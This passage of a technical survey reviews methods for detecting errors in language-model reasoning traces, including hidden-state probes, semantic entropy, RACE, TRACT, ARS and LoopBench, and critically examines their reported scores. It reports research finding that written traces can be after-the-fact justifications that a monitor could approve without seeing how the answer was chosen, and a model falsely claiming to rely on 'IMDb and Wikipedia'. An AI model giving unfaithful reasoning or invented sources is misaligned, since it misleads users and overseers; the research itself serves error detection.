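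OpenAI has used a similar method on its own models. AIgazine reports that, for GPT-5.2, a grading model with web access checked answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. It found that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error.

The gap between error rates per claim and per response also appears in OpenAI's April 2026 system card (a safety report that comes with a new model) for *GPT-5.5*. OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, which are harder than normal traffic. It found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. For example, suppose a model makes 10 claims per response and 2% of them are wrong. If its errors are independent, about 18% of its responses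 contain one. A newer model with 23% fewer errors per claim but 13 claims per response would also have an error in about 18% of its responses.

The card doesn't explain how OpenAI checked the claims. In later cards, including the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also measures how often the new model repeats the error the user flagged. Looking for one known claim is easier than checking every claim in a response, but the result is meaningful only if the user was right.

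## A probe that scores reasoning while it is being written

A system that searches for evidence usually starts once the model has finished writing, but a probe can score each step as it appears. A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states the model already computes, so it adds very little work. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores for probes on reasoning steps than the Scientist QA researchers found on answers. SAPLMA, a probe both groups ran on Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUC of 0.83 on the reasoning steps and 0.66 on the Scientist QA answers. A probe's score on one task is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

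### One label for the step, another for the reasoning so far

Lu and colleagues treat each sentence as a step and give it two labels. The step label records whether the sentence introduces anything incorrect or unsupported. The prefix label records whether the reasoning up to and including that sentence (the prefix) has gone wrong. In a version of the chair trace where the model corrects itself, the labels would be:

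| Text | Step label | Prefix label |
|---|---|---|
| The extra is 192 euros. | Sound | Sound |
| 192 is 25% of 960. | Faulty | Faulty |
| French sales tax is 20%. | Sound | Faulty |
| In fact 192 is 20% of 960, so the extra is sales tax. | Sound | Sound |

In the third row, the prefix label stays "faulty" because the model has not yet corrected the 25%. Labeling prefixes this way suits reasoning models, which often reconsider their first answer. However, these labels, like those in *Hard2Verify*, don't distinguish false steps from unsupported ones.

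### How the probe computes its two scores

The probe first combines the hidden states of a step's tokens into one list of numbers, the step vector. In a step of *L* tokens, token *j* gets a weight proportional to *e* to the power (*j* − 1)/(*L* − 1), so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. In a five-token step the weights are 11%, 15%, 19%, 24% and 31%. Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states reflect more of the sentence.

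The step vector leaves out the tokens of earlier steps because, if it averaged over the whole trace, each new sentence would hardly change it. Leaving them out seems to matter more than the exact weights. On Llama, the weighted vector detected faulty steps with an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.855 for the step's last token alone and 0.823 for a plain average over the trace so far.

One classifier uses the step vector to produce a step score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the step is faulty. A second classifier takes the vector and the step score and produces a prefix score. The second classifier keeps no record of earlier scores, but it can still react to earlier mistakes because the model attends to the whole trace so far at every token, so the current hidden states partly reflect what came before.

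Training uses two penalties. The first applies when the prefix score differs from the prefix label, and counts more at the final step. The second applies only when the step score *s* is higher than the prefix score *p*, and equals (*s* − *p*)² × *s*². With *s* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.4, the second penalty is about 0.20. With *s* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.1, it is only about 0.004, so low step scores have little effect.

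A high step score therefore pushes the prefix score up, but a low step score does not force it down. The prefix score can still fall after a correction, because the prefix labels in the training data also fall after corrections.

In practice, the prefix score can fall too slowly after the reasoning recovers. In one example, the model had to say when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identified Descartes, then drifted into an irrelevant discussion of his birthplace and made up a city, and the score rose from 0.22 to 0.88. The model then returned to the question and found the right dates. Claude, which supplied the labels, marked the last eight steps as sound, but the score fell only to 0.71 over those steps.

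Lu and colleagues present this as a successful recovery, but their alarm threshold is 0.5. A system that stopped the model at that threshold would have cut off a trace that was going to end in the right answer, and one that waited until the end would still have rejected the answer.

### Good scores on steps, mixed scores on whole traces

The data contain 202,265 steps from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions come from MuSiQue, where each answer requires several facts, and BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles. This table shows the main results:

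| Model | AUC, steps | AUC, finished traces | Accuracy, finished traces | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner verdict | Sound traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.878 | 0.727 | 78.0% | 73.5% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.867 | 0.811 | 76.1% | 66.6% | about 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.933 | 0.922 | 87.5% | 51.7% | about 9% |

For finished traces, the verdict is the prefix score at the last step. The last two columns follow from the published rates if the test traces have the same share of wrong answers as the full data. Accuracy on single steps was 80% for Llama, 79% for Qwen and 93% for DeepSeek. The paper's introduction mentions "over 87% accuracy at both levels", but that figure roughly matches the AUCs.

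On Llama, the probe is hardly better than a program that flags every trace. Wrong answers are so common there that always guessing "faulty" would be right 73.5% of the time, and perhaps more often on the test traces. LLM-Check, a rival method in the same comparison, has an accuracy of 77.27% and an F1 of 87.18, which is exactly what flagging every trace would give if 77.27% of the test traces were faulty. In that case, the probe's 78.0% accuracy would be an improvement of less than one point, and the probe would wrongly flag about 77% of sound traces. Its scores do contain some information, with an AUC of 0.727, so a higher threshold might give a better balance between catching faulty traces and wrongly flagging sound ones.

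The DeepSeek result is much stronger. By the same calculation, the probe catches about 83% of the traces with wrong answers and wrongly flags about 9% of the others. DeepSeek is also the only one of the three models trained to write long reasoning traces, so its result is the most relevant to this report.

Early faults are harder to catch. The probes that Lu and colleagues compared caught 31% to 34% of the faulty steps in the first third of Llama's traces and over 80% in the last third, with precision of about 75% in both. Yet the AUC was higher for early steps (0.89) than for late ones (0.82), so early faults tend to score above sound steps but often below the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold near the start would catch more of them and raise more false alarms. An early alarm is also more useful, since it can stop the model before it writes the rest of the trace.

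### Labels made with the answer known

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels. It first checked the model's final answer against the answer key, so it knew whether the answer was right when it labelled the steps. If the answer was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to find the point where the reasoning went wrong. Lu and colleagues discarded any trace whose last prefix label did not match the verdict on the answer, and any trace with implausible changes, such as a recovery on a faulty step after five or more steps in a bad state.

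The final AUC therefore measures how well the probe predicts wrong answers. A trace that reaches the right answer by a lucky guess has to end with a "sound" label. The step labels can still mark the guess, but detecting it doesn't improve the probe's final AUC.

The filtering may also make the test easier than ordinary use. About 2,500 usable traces remained from Llama's 3,400 questions, and the removed traces that Claude found hard to label consistently are probably harder for a probe too. Human experts reviewed 5% of the remaining traces and agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time. But only 14% of the DeepSeek model's steps are labeled "faulty", so if 4% of all its step labels were wrong, more than a quarter of the "faulty" labels could be wrong.

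One of the paper's examples contains two labelling problems. A logic puzzle about five golfers states that Mya finished second-to-last, then asks which golfer finished second-to-last. The model correctly chose Mya, but the printed answer key says Dan, so the paper counts the trace as a failure and describes it as a "catastrophic collapse". The reasoning was still full of contradictory rankings, but with the correct key, the rules would have required the last prefix label to be "sound".

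The other problem is at step 12, where the model wrote that Ana could not have finished below Mya if Mya was second-to-last. This is false, because Ana could have been last. Claude labelled the step sound, but the prefix score jumped from 0.24 to 0.52, and Lu and colleagues themselves call the step a critical error. In the published scores, this alarm would count as a mistake by the probe. At least one labelling error therefore got through the checks, though a single example can't show how common such errors are.

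### Looking for a jump in the hidden states

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, study how the hidden states change between steps. They average the hidden states within each step to get one point per step, and treat the trace as a path through those points. They hypothesize that the move at the first error is unusual compared with the moves at sound steps.

To make such moves easier to see, they project each point onto 16 directions chosen to separate first errors from sound steps. If *z*ₜ is the projected position at step *t*, the length of *z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁ measures how far the path moved, and the length of *z*ₜ − 2*z*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ₋₂ measures how much the movement changed. Other features record the position and whether the path kept its direction. In their data, 84% of first errors fell outside the usual range of sound steps, compared with 41% of steps after an error.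 This supports looking for the jump at the first error, since later steps often move back toward the normal region.

They prove that the method will probably find the first error if that error causes a jump clearly larger than the normal variation. Whether real errors cause such jumps is an empirical question.

The detector has two versions. The "teacher" has an AUC of 0.91 on ProcessBench, but it needs the true labels of the trace it is scoring, because it measures each step's distance from the average of the sound steps. Alvarez and Baheri say it can't be used as a detector and only shows that the hidden states contain a signal. The "student" is trained to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone. It reads the finished trace in both directions, so unlike the probe of Lu and colleagues, it can't flag a problem while the model is writing.

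The student's AUC on ProcessBench is 0.75, better than the simpler methods in the comparison. It is worse at finding the first error, which it got right for 34% of traces, compared with 46% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each token.

The student also fails to transfer to other models and datasets. Its AUC was about 0.94 on the language model it had learned from, but 0.33 to 0.59 on others, which is about as good as guessing or worse. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.63. On PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions, it fell from 0.998 to 0.51, so the near-perfect score probably came from something peculiar to that dataset.

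Lu and colleagues report no comparable transfer tests. They trained and tested a separate probe for each model on the same mix of questions, so the probes' scores may also fall on a new model or task.

### How much hidden states add to the text

A probe could also succeed by picking up features visible in the text, such as length or frequent backtracking. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model rechecked its work, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger one. The hidden states improved the AUC, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had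 set in advance as a meaningful gain.

Lu and colleagues did not include such a text-only baseline, but one of their results suggests it would have done fairly well. They say the early layers mainly process the words themselves, and hidden states from Llama's second layer still gave an AUC of 0.827 on steps, compared with 0.880 from the best layer.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found small gains from adding hidden states to a baseline for short answers. The baseline combined the text, the probabilities the model gave to its tokens and the agreement between repeated answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC rose by 0.004 when the model had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The identifier task left little room to improve, since on another model the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98. A probe may still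 be worth using when it adds little accuracy, because generating repeated answers is slow.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a probe can detect a signal missing from the text. After only the first step of a trace, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that counted words in the same step. The model's own confidence ratings were no help, at 4.55 out of 5 for traces that ended in a wrong answer and 4.87 for the rest.

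The first-step result should be read with caution because it comes from 89 traces of one small model, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.84, and because counting words is a weak way to read a text. The probe might also be detecting hard problems instead of bad reasoning. To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces on the same problem, and the wrong ones scored clearly higher for three of four ordinary models. They found no such difference for a DeepSeek reasoning model, though only 14 problems had both kinds of trace.

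Detecting a bad trace also did not help the model correct it. On the smaller of two models, choosing the best of 12 attempts per problem by probe score gave 62% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 75%. Retrying every problem lowered accuracy by three points, and replacing the hidden states with ones from a correct trace made it much worse.

Finding the step that made a trace fail is harder still. Subhnil and colleagues had the model finish each wrong trace several times from different points, and looked for the step after which it almost never reached the right answer. This may not be the first faulty step, because a model can recover from a mistake. No single probe located the step better than a rule that always pointed to a fixed fraction of the way through the trace, but an average of five probes beat the rule in one of two set-ups.

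With the larger model, the probe also gave at least an even chance of ending correctly to 81% of the traces that a single step had ruined, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that could still have recovered. A different probe on the same hidden states gave the ruined traces lower scores than the recoverable ones, so the pattern depends on how researchers train the probe. The results may understate what probes can do, because the labels rest on only 4 to 16 attempts per point and some of the stored hidden states came from the wrong step.

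### When the written trace does not reflect the computation

Reading hidden states makes most sense if the written trace is a poor record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers disagree about how often this is true. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had little effect on the answer, and a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace a readable trace. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares the trace to mumbling that helps someone remember, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says instead that the company's model reasons as a human would, and that some of the critical findings came from now-obsolete models.

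Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that the answer depends partly on how hard the question is. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions, and used three methods to predict the final choice from an unfinished trace:

- A probe read the hidden states so far.
- The researchers cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately.
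- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and reported whether it pointed to an answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the choice. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answer and the text reader all started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also measured the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improved over the trace, with 0 meaning they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier set and 0.012 on the harder one. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its hidden states even on hard questions.

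An early answer doesn't make the rest of the trace pointless, because the model may be checking a first guess. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in traces where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, which suggests that they often reflect real changes. But if the answer is already settled, the later steps may be a justification written afterwards, and a critic could approve every one of them without learning how the model chose its answer. (Other researchers have trained probes to detect repetition, in *LoopBench*, and reasoning that continues after the answer has been found, in *ROM*.)

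This argument only partly supports the probe of Lu and colleagues. Claude labeled the steps by reading the text, so the probe learns to predict a reader's judgment of it. The probe may do so earlier than a reader could, because its training also used the final answers. None of the training labels mark a mismatch between the text and the computation, and the probe can't identify the missing evidence that makes a claim unsupported.

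### Access to the hidden states

Probes need more access to a model than critics do. Anyone can run one on an open model such as Llama or Qwen, but companies that sell closed models don't normally give customers the hidden states. Some don't even provide the full trace. Chen and colleagues counted Anthropic among the companies that provide it, but Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic keeps raw traces private. The companies could run probes on their own models, but would probably have to retrain the probes for each new version.

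In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) avoid this problem by probing a second model. An open "observer" model reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer, and a probe reads the observer's hidden states, so the method can check text from a closed model. They trained the probe on 15,090 answers with human labels and tested it on 2,700 others from six models. The AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the observer. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data lowered the AUC by only about 0.02.

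Asking the same observers directly whether the answer was supported gave AUCs from 0.418 to 0.728. This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the observers had none. Running the observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training lowered the probe's AUC by 0.02 to 0.16.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested answers based on documents, not reasoning traces. An observer would have a further limitation on traces because its hidden states come from reading the text, not from the computation that produced it. It might detect an unsupported claim, but if the model's answer was fixed before the trace was written, the observer could detect this only from signs in the text.

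## FORCE and REMOVE: whether detectors read the reasoning or only the answer

Many detectors work without access to a model's hidden states by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Some newer ones also compare the reasoning that leads to the answers. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors respond to the reasoning at all in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. They changed only the final answer in each trace and measured how well the detectors still worked.

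### Measuring disagreement between answers

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. Another language model sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France.
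3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a model generates ten explanations of the chair invoice, seven citing sales tax and three citing a delivery charge. The entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if all ten gave the same reason, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each gave a different one. The entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so seven explanations citing delivery and three citing tax would also score 0.61, and ten citing delivery would score zero.

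Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. The software sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in another, the software treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

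Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect errors that change from one attempt to the next, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They say the method does not help with errors that a model makes consistently.

They also adapted it to longer text, using 21 short biographies written by GPT-4. A model split each biography into claims and, for each claim, wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software measured the disagreement. The same procedure might expose some ungrounded steps in a reasoning trace. If the model had invented the delivery charge of 192 euros, it could well give other amounts when asked again what delivery cost.

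### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave four models trivia and science questions and called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A result at or below chance is expected because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy and some right answers have more.

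In a wider set of models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. So sampling probably misses a growing share of errors as models improve. A second model can help, since different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's hidden states to a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC on self-consistent science errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

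Repeated errors may also explain why semantic entropy did little better than guessing on Scientist QA. If a description strongly suggests Einstein, it will suggest Einstein in every sample.

### Errors that reasoning hides

A model that reasons before answering can become more confident in a wrong answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked about the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With step-by-step reasoning, the model answered wrongly and wrote that it was relying on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The claim about sources is ungrounded speculation, since the model was answering from memory. Repeated sampling did better in this case because a few samples named the right film, *The Kentuckian*.

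Cheng and colleagues compared eight detectors on answers written with and without such reasoning. The AUC fell with the reasoning in 440 of 768 set-ups (57%). SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which has a model judge an answer against other samples, got worse in 68 of its 96 set-ups. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states of repeated answers vary, got worse in 48 of 96.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The counts show the direction of each change but not its size, and 57% is not far above half. Reasoning also changed which errors were left to detect. On one set of science questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, and the few remaining errors may be hard for any detector to find.

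### Adding the reasoning to the comparison

RACE, a detector from Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, uses the traces as well as the answers. A small model first cuts each trace down to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- **Reasoning consistency:** how strongly the other traces contradict each step of the main one, with more weight on steps that matter more to the answer.
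- **Answer uncertainty:** a refined version of semantic entropy.
- **Alignment:** how well the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers.
- **Speculation:** the share of names in the full trace that do not appear in the shortened one.

The researchers tested RACE on six reasoning models and four sets of factual questions. Its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, and it beat the older methods in nearly every case.

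The speculation score contributed very little. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.57 when used alone, and removing it lowered RACE's performance by less than half a point out of 100. Answer uncertainty alone reached 0.74 to 0.78, and reasoning consistency alone did slightly better.

The score's definition helps explain this. If a model considers a name and then drops it, the name is missing from the shortened trace and the score goes up. If the model invents a name and bases its answer on it, the name stays in the shortened trace and the score does not go up. So the score penalises abandoned ideas, which are usually harmless, but not unsupported claims that the model relied on.

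### Changing only the answer

Zollicoffer and colleagues devised two tests. FORCE replaces the final answer of every response with the correct one, in a standard format. REMOVE deletes the lines that state an answer. In the faulty chair trace, FORCE would keep the reasoning about a delivery charge and end with "Final Answer: sales tax". REMOVE would keep the same reasoning with no final line. In both tests, each response keeps the label based on its original answer.

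The researchers used four benchmarks: tracking objects that people swap, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500), and judging causal claims (CausalT5K). Five models answered each question ten times, and eight detectors scored the same responses. This table gives the AUC under FORCE and then under REMOVE. The last column averages the published results over all 20 combinations of benchmark and model.

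| Detector | GPQA Diamond, Gemma-3-27B | MATH-500, Nemotron-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| Semantic negentropy | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.54 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| TRACT | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.68 |

Semantic negentropy is semantic entropy rescaled so that a high value means agreement. It scored exactly 0.50 under FORCE in all 20 combinations, and so did a detector that counts how often the same answer recurs. Any method that compares only final answers must score 0.50 here, because when all ten answers to each question are identical, every question gets the same score and every pair of one faulty and one sound item is a tie. The result confirms that the method used only the answers, but it doesn't show how well semantic entropy works in normal use.

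The 0.80 under REMOVE is harder to interpret. Zollicoffer and colleagues take the jump from 0.50 as a sign that the detector depends on how the answer is presented. With no answer line to compare, the software presumably compared the remaining text, which often still contains the result. For example, deleting the last line of a mathematical solution leaves the answer in place if the line before it reads "so *x* = 14". REMOVE is therefore a weaker test than FORCE of whether a detector can work without the answer.

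RACE's AUC of 0.24 is worse than guessing, since it usually gave correct responses higher risk scores than incorrect ones. This is unlikely to be noise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if half the answers were wrong, the 95% margin around an AUC of 0.50 would be about 0.08. On other tests, RACE's AUC rose in some cases and fell in others between FORCE and REMOVE. On object tracking, it fell from 0.76 to 0.55 with Gemma and rose from 0.28 to 0.76 with Nemotron. On MATH-500 with Amazon's Nova Pro, it barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72.

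A change in AUC under FORCE counts against a detector only if the AUC falls to chance or below. Zollicoffer and colleagues expect a detector that reads the reasoning to keep roughly the same AUC. But a careful critic's AUC could rise, because FORCE creates mismatches between the reasoning and the answer mainly in responses that were originally wrong. Such a critic would flag, for example, a trace about delivery charges that ends in "sales tax".

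A method can also be stable and still detect poorly. Cosine similarity converts each response into a list of numbers and measures how alike the lists are. Changing one line barely affects the result, so the method was about as stable as TRACT on average, but its AUC was only 0.57. The sampling methods also had less variation to measure than usual, because the researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how much repeated answers vary, to 0.3. The original tests of semantic entropy and RACE used 1.0.

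### What TRACT measures

TRACT is the researchers' own detector. It needs no second model. It deletes the lines that announce an answer, then counts words, punctuation and steps in the ten traces. Its eleven features fall into three groups:

- Coherence covers the number of question marks and words per step, and how often a step is no longer than the one before it.
- Structure covers whether hedging words such as "perhaps" become more frequent, whether step lengths become more erratic, and how many steps the longest of the ten traces has. Colons and one long, concentrated step count as good signs.
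- Content covers how much the traces differ in vocabulary at the midpoint and in the last step, and how often neighbouring steps repeat a capitalised word.

The vocabulary difference between two steps is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct words that appear in both. "The extra is sales tax" and "The extra is a delivery charge" share three of their eight distinct words, so they differ by 0.625.

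TRACT rescales the features and adds them up with fixed weights, except that it reduces the weights of the coherence and content groups when the traces average close to 28 words per step. Those two groups have zero weight at 28 words, 63% of their full weight at 38, and 99% at 50. The stated reason is that cues such as question marks mean less in wordy prose, but by that reasoning TRACT should also ignore them at 50 words per step.

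Of these features, self-questioning and growing hedging may indicate ungrounded speculation, while repeated names and one unusually long trace may indicate unbounded expansion. But TRACT gives one score to all ten traces together, so the score can't show which fault is present or where.

Its AUC under FORCE ranged from 0.45 for Nova Pro to 0.84 for Nemotron, both on the object-tracking task. All five models had the same instructions, so the difference probably reflects how each one writes, and a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another.

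TRACT is stable partly because it deletes answer lines before it starts, but it was not fully independent of the answer. On MATH-500 with GPT-OSS-120B, its AUC fell from 0.81 on the original traces to 0.69 under FORCE and 0.70 under REMOVE. The answer most likely still reaches TRACT through the words of the last step, which may contain the result. The content features alone averaged 0.80 on MATH-500, higher than either of the other two feature groups, so on mathematics TRACT may partly be checking whether ten answers agree.

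Agreement between answers helps predict errors. When Zollicoffer and colleagues combined TRACT with the count of repeated answers on unmodified traces, the average AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right has no reason to leave that count out.

The labels limit what any of these scores can show about reasoning. They depend on whether the original final answer was correct, whereas in *Hard2Verify* experts judged each step. A lucky guess therefore counts as sound, and a trace with good reasoning but a copying mistake in the last line counts as faulty, even after FORCE has corrected that line. As a result, a perfect judge of reasoning would score below 1. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and say that TRACT does not check whether any step is correct.

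### Hedging as a warning sign

Several studies have found that models hedge more when they are wrong, but the difference is small. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Yet 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found "might", "could" and "I think" more often in incorrect reasoning.

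*Wrong with Confidence* includes a direct test of whether models say when they are guessing. Some of its questions left out what they referred to, so a model could answer only by assuming something. Of 471 attempted answers to these questions, only 27 stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Only 27.3% of the wrong answers to these questions contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, so a search for hedges would have missed most of the wrong guesses.

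Hedging can also be honest caution, and TRACT may penalise it. Its hedging feature is the slope of a straight line fitted to the number of hedging words in each step, with position running from 0 to 1 along the trace. The eight-step chair trace has one hedging word, the "perhaps" in step 6, which gives a slope of about 0.29. If step 7, which contains the fault, had also included the word ("Perhaps the delivery cost 192 euros"), the slope would be about 0.76. Other features might offset this, but the hedging feature alone would make the more honest trace look more suspicious.

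A fixed word list can also misidentify doubt. TRACT's list includes "however" and "although", which often mark contrast rather than doubt. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) points out that reasoning models don't share one vocabulary for uncertainty, so it builds a separate list for each model from unlabelled traces. It also compares hedging with words that indicate checking. This comparison is more relevant here because a guess that the model goes on to verify is not a fault.

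### Testing how firmly the trace supports the answer

Adding the trace does not always help, even when the detector can use hidden states. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared the same answers with and without the preceding trace, so the result can't be due to a change in which errors remained. At some layers, including the trace made detection worse. Their explanation is that hidden states also carry the trace's style, which varies a lot and has little to do with whether the answer is right.

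Their remedy, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is called ARS. It looks for answers that change easily:

1. The model writes its trace. At the last token, the software adds a little random noise to the hidden state and lets the model write an answer. It does this six times.
2. The model judges whether each new answer agrees with the original.
3. The software trains a simple linear map that moves the hidden states of agreeing answers closer together and pushes those of disagreeing answers apart.
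4. An ordinary detector then works on the mapped hidden states.

The noise is needed only in training, so scoring a new answer requires no extra samples. On the TruthfulQA test questions, the final scoring took about 0.02 seconds, compared with 1,032 seconds for semantic entropy. The AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.87 with CCS, a probe that needs no labels for right and wrong answers, and from 0.79 to 0.84 with a probe trained on labelled answers. On the same questions, semantic entropy reached 0.66 and RACE reached 0.68.

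The gain with CCS depends heavily on the training settings. Raising one parameter of the training formula from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.64, which is below the score without ARS. Halving the number of examples in each training batch lowered it to 0.69. The evidence for transfer to new questions is modest, though Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer as reliable. A map trained on school mathematics gave an AUC of 0.88 on trivia, but a labelled probe reached 0.87 on the trivia questions without a map.

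The older detectors' scores vary between studies too. RACE's developers reported an AUC of 0.82 on TriviaQA with a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues ran the official RACE code with the same model, also on TriviaQA questions, and got 0.50. The two groups used different prompts and different models to judge correctness, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

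ARS measures how easily the answer changes once the reasoning is finished, not whether the reasoning is sound. This makes it an internal counterpart to asking the same question again. It probably has a similar weakness, because noise may not change a wrong answer that the trace strongly supports. If the trace strongly supported a delivery cost of 192 euros, for example, the answer could stay the same all six times.

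## LoopBench: reasoning that repeats itself

Most of the detectors described so far look for wrong or unsupported claims. Detecting unbounded expansion requires different methods, and loops are its easiest form to detect. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of problems designed to provoke loops. The paper's probes recognised loops almost perfectly once the repetition had started, but produced many false alarms when predicting loops in advance.

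### Problems that cause loops

LoopBench has 700 problems written by GPT-5, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks involve arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division and Newton's method, which improves an estimate of a root step by step. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, finding a path through a grid, and puzzles in which people work out hidden numbers from what others know. The prompt includes an instruction to write out every step.

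Duan and colleagues count two kinds of loop. In a number loop, the model repeats a group of digits until the repetition is more than 500 tokens long. In a statement loop, it repeats the same sentence or group of sentences. This table shows how often some of the models looped:

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | All loops, LoopBench | All loops, AIME 2025 | All loops, SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
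| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns show ordinary benchmarks of competition mathematics and graduate-level questions, where loops were much rarer. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 3.3% is a single loop. Claude and Gemini had the lowest rates of the closed models tested, but both versions date from 2025. Number loops occurred in every type of model, while statement loops occurred mostly in open reasoning models.

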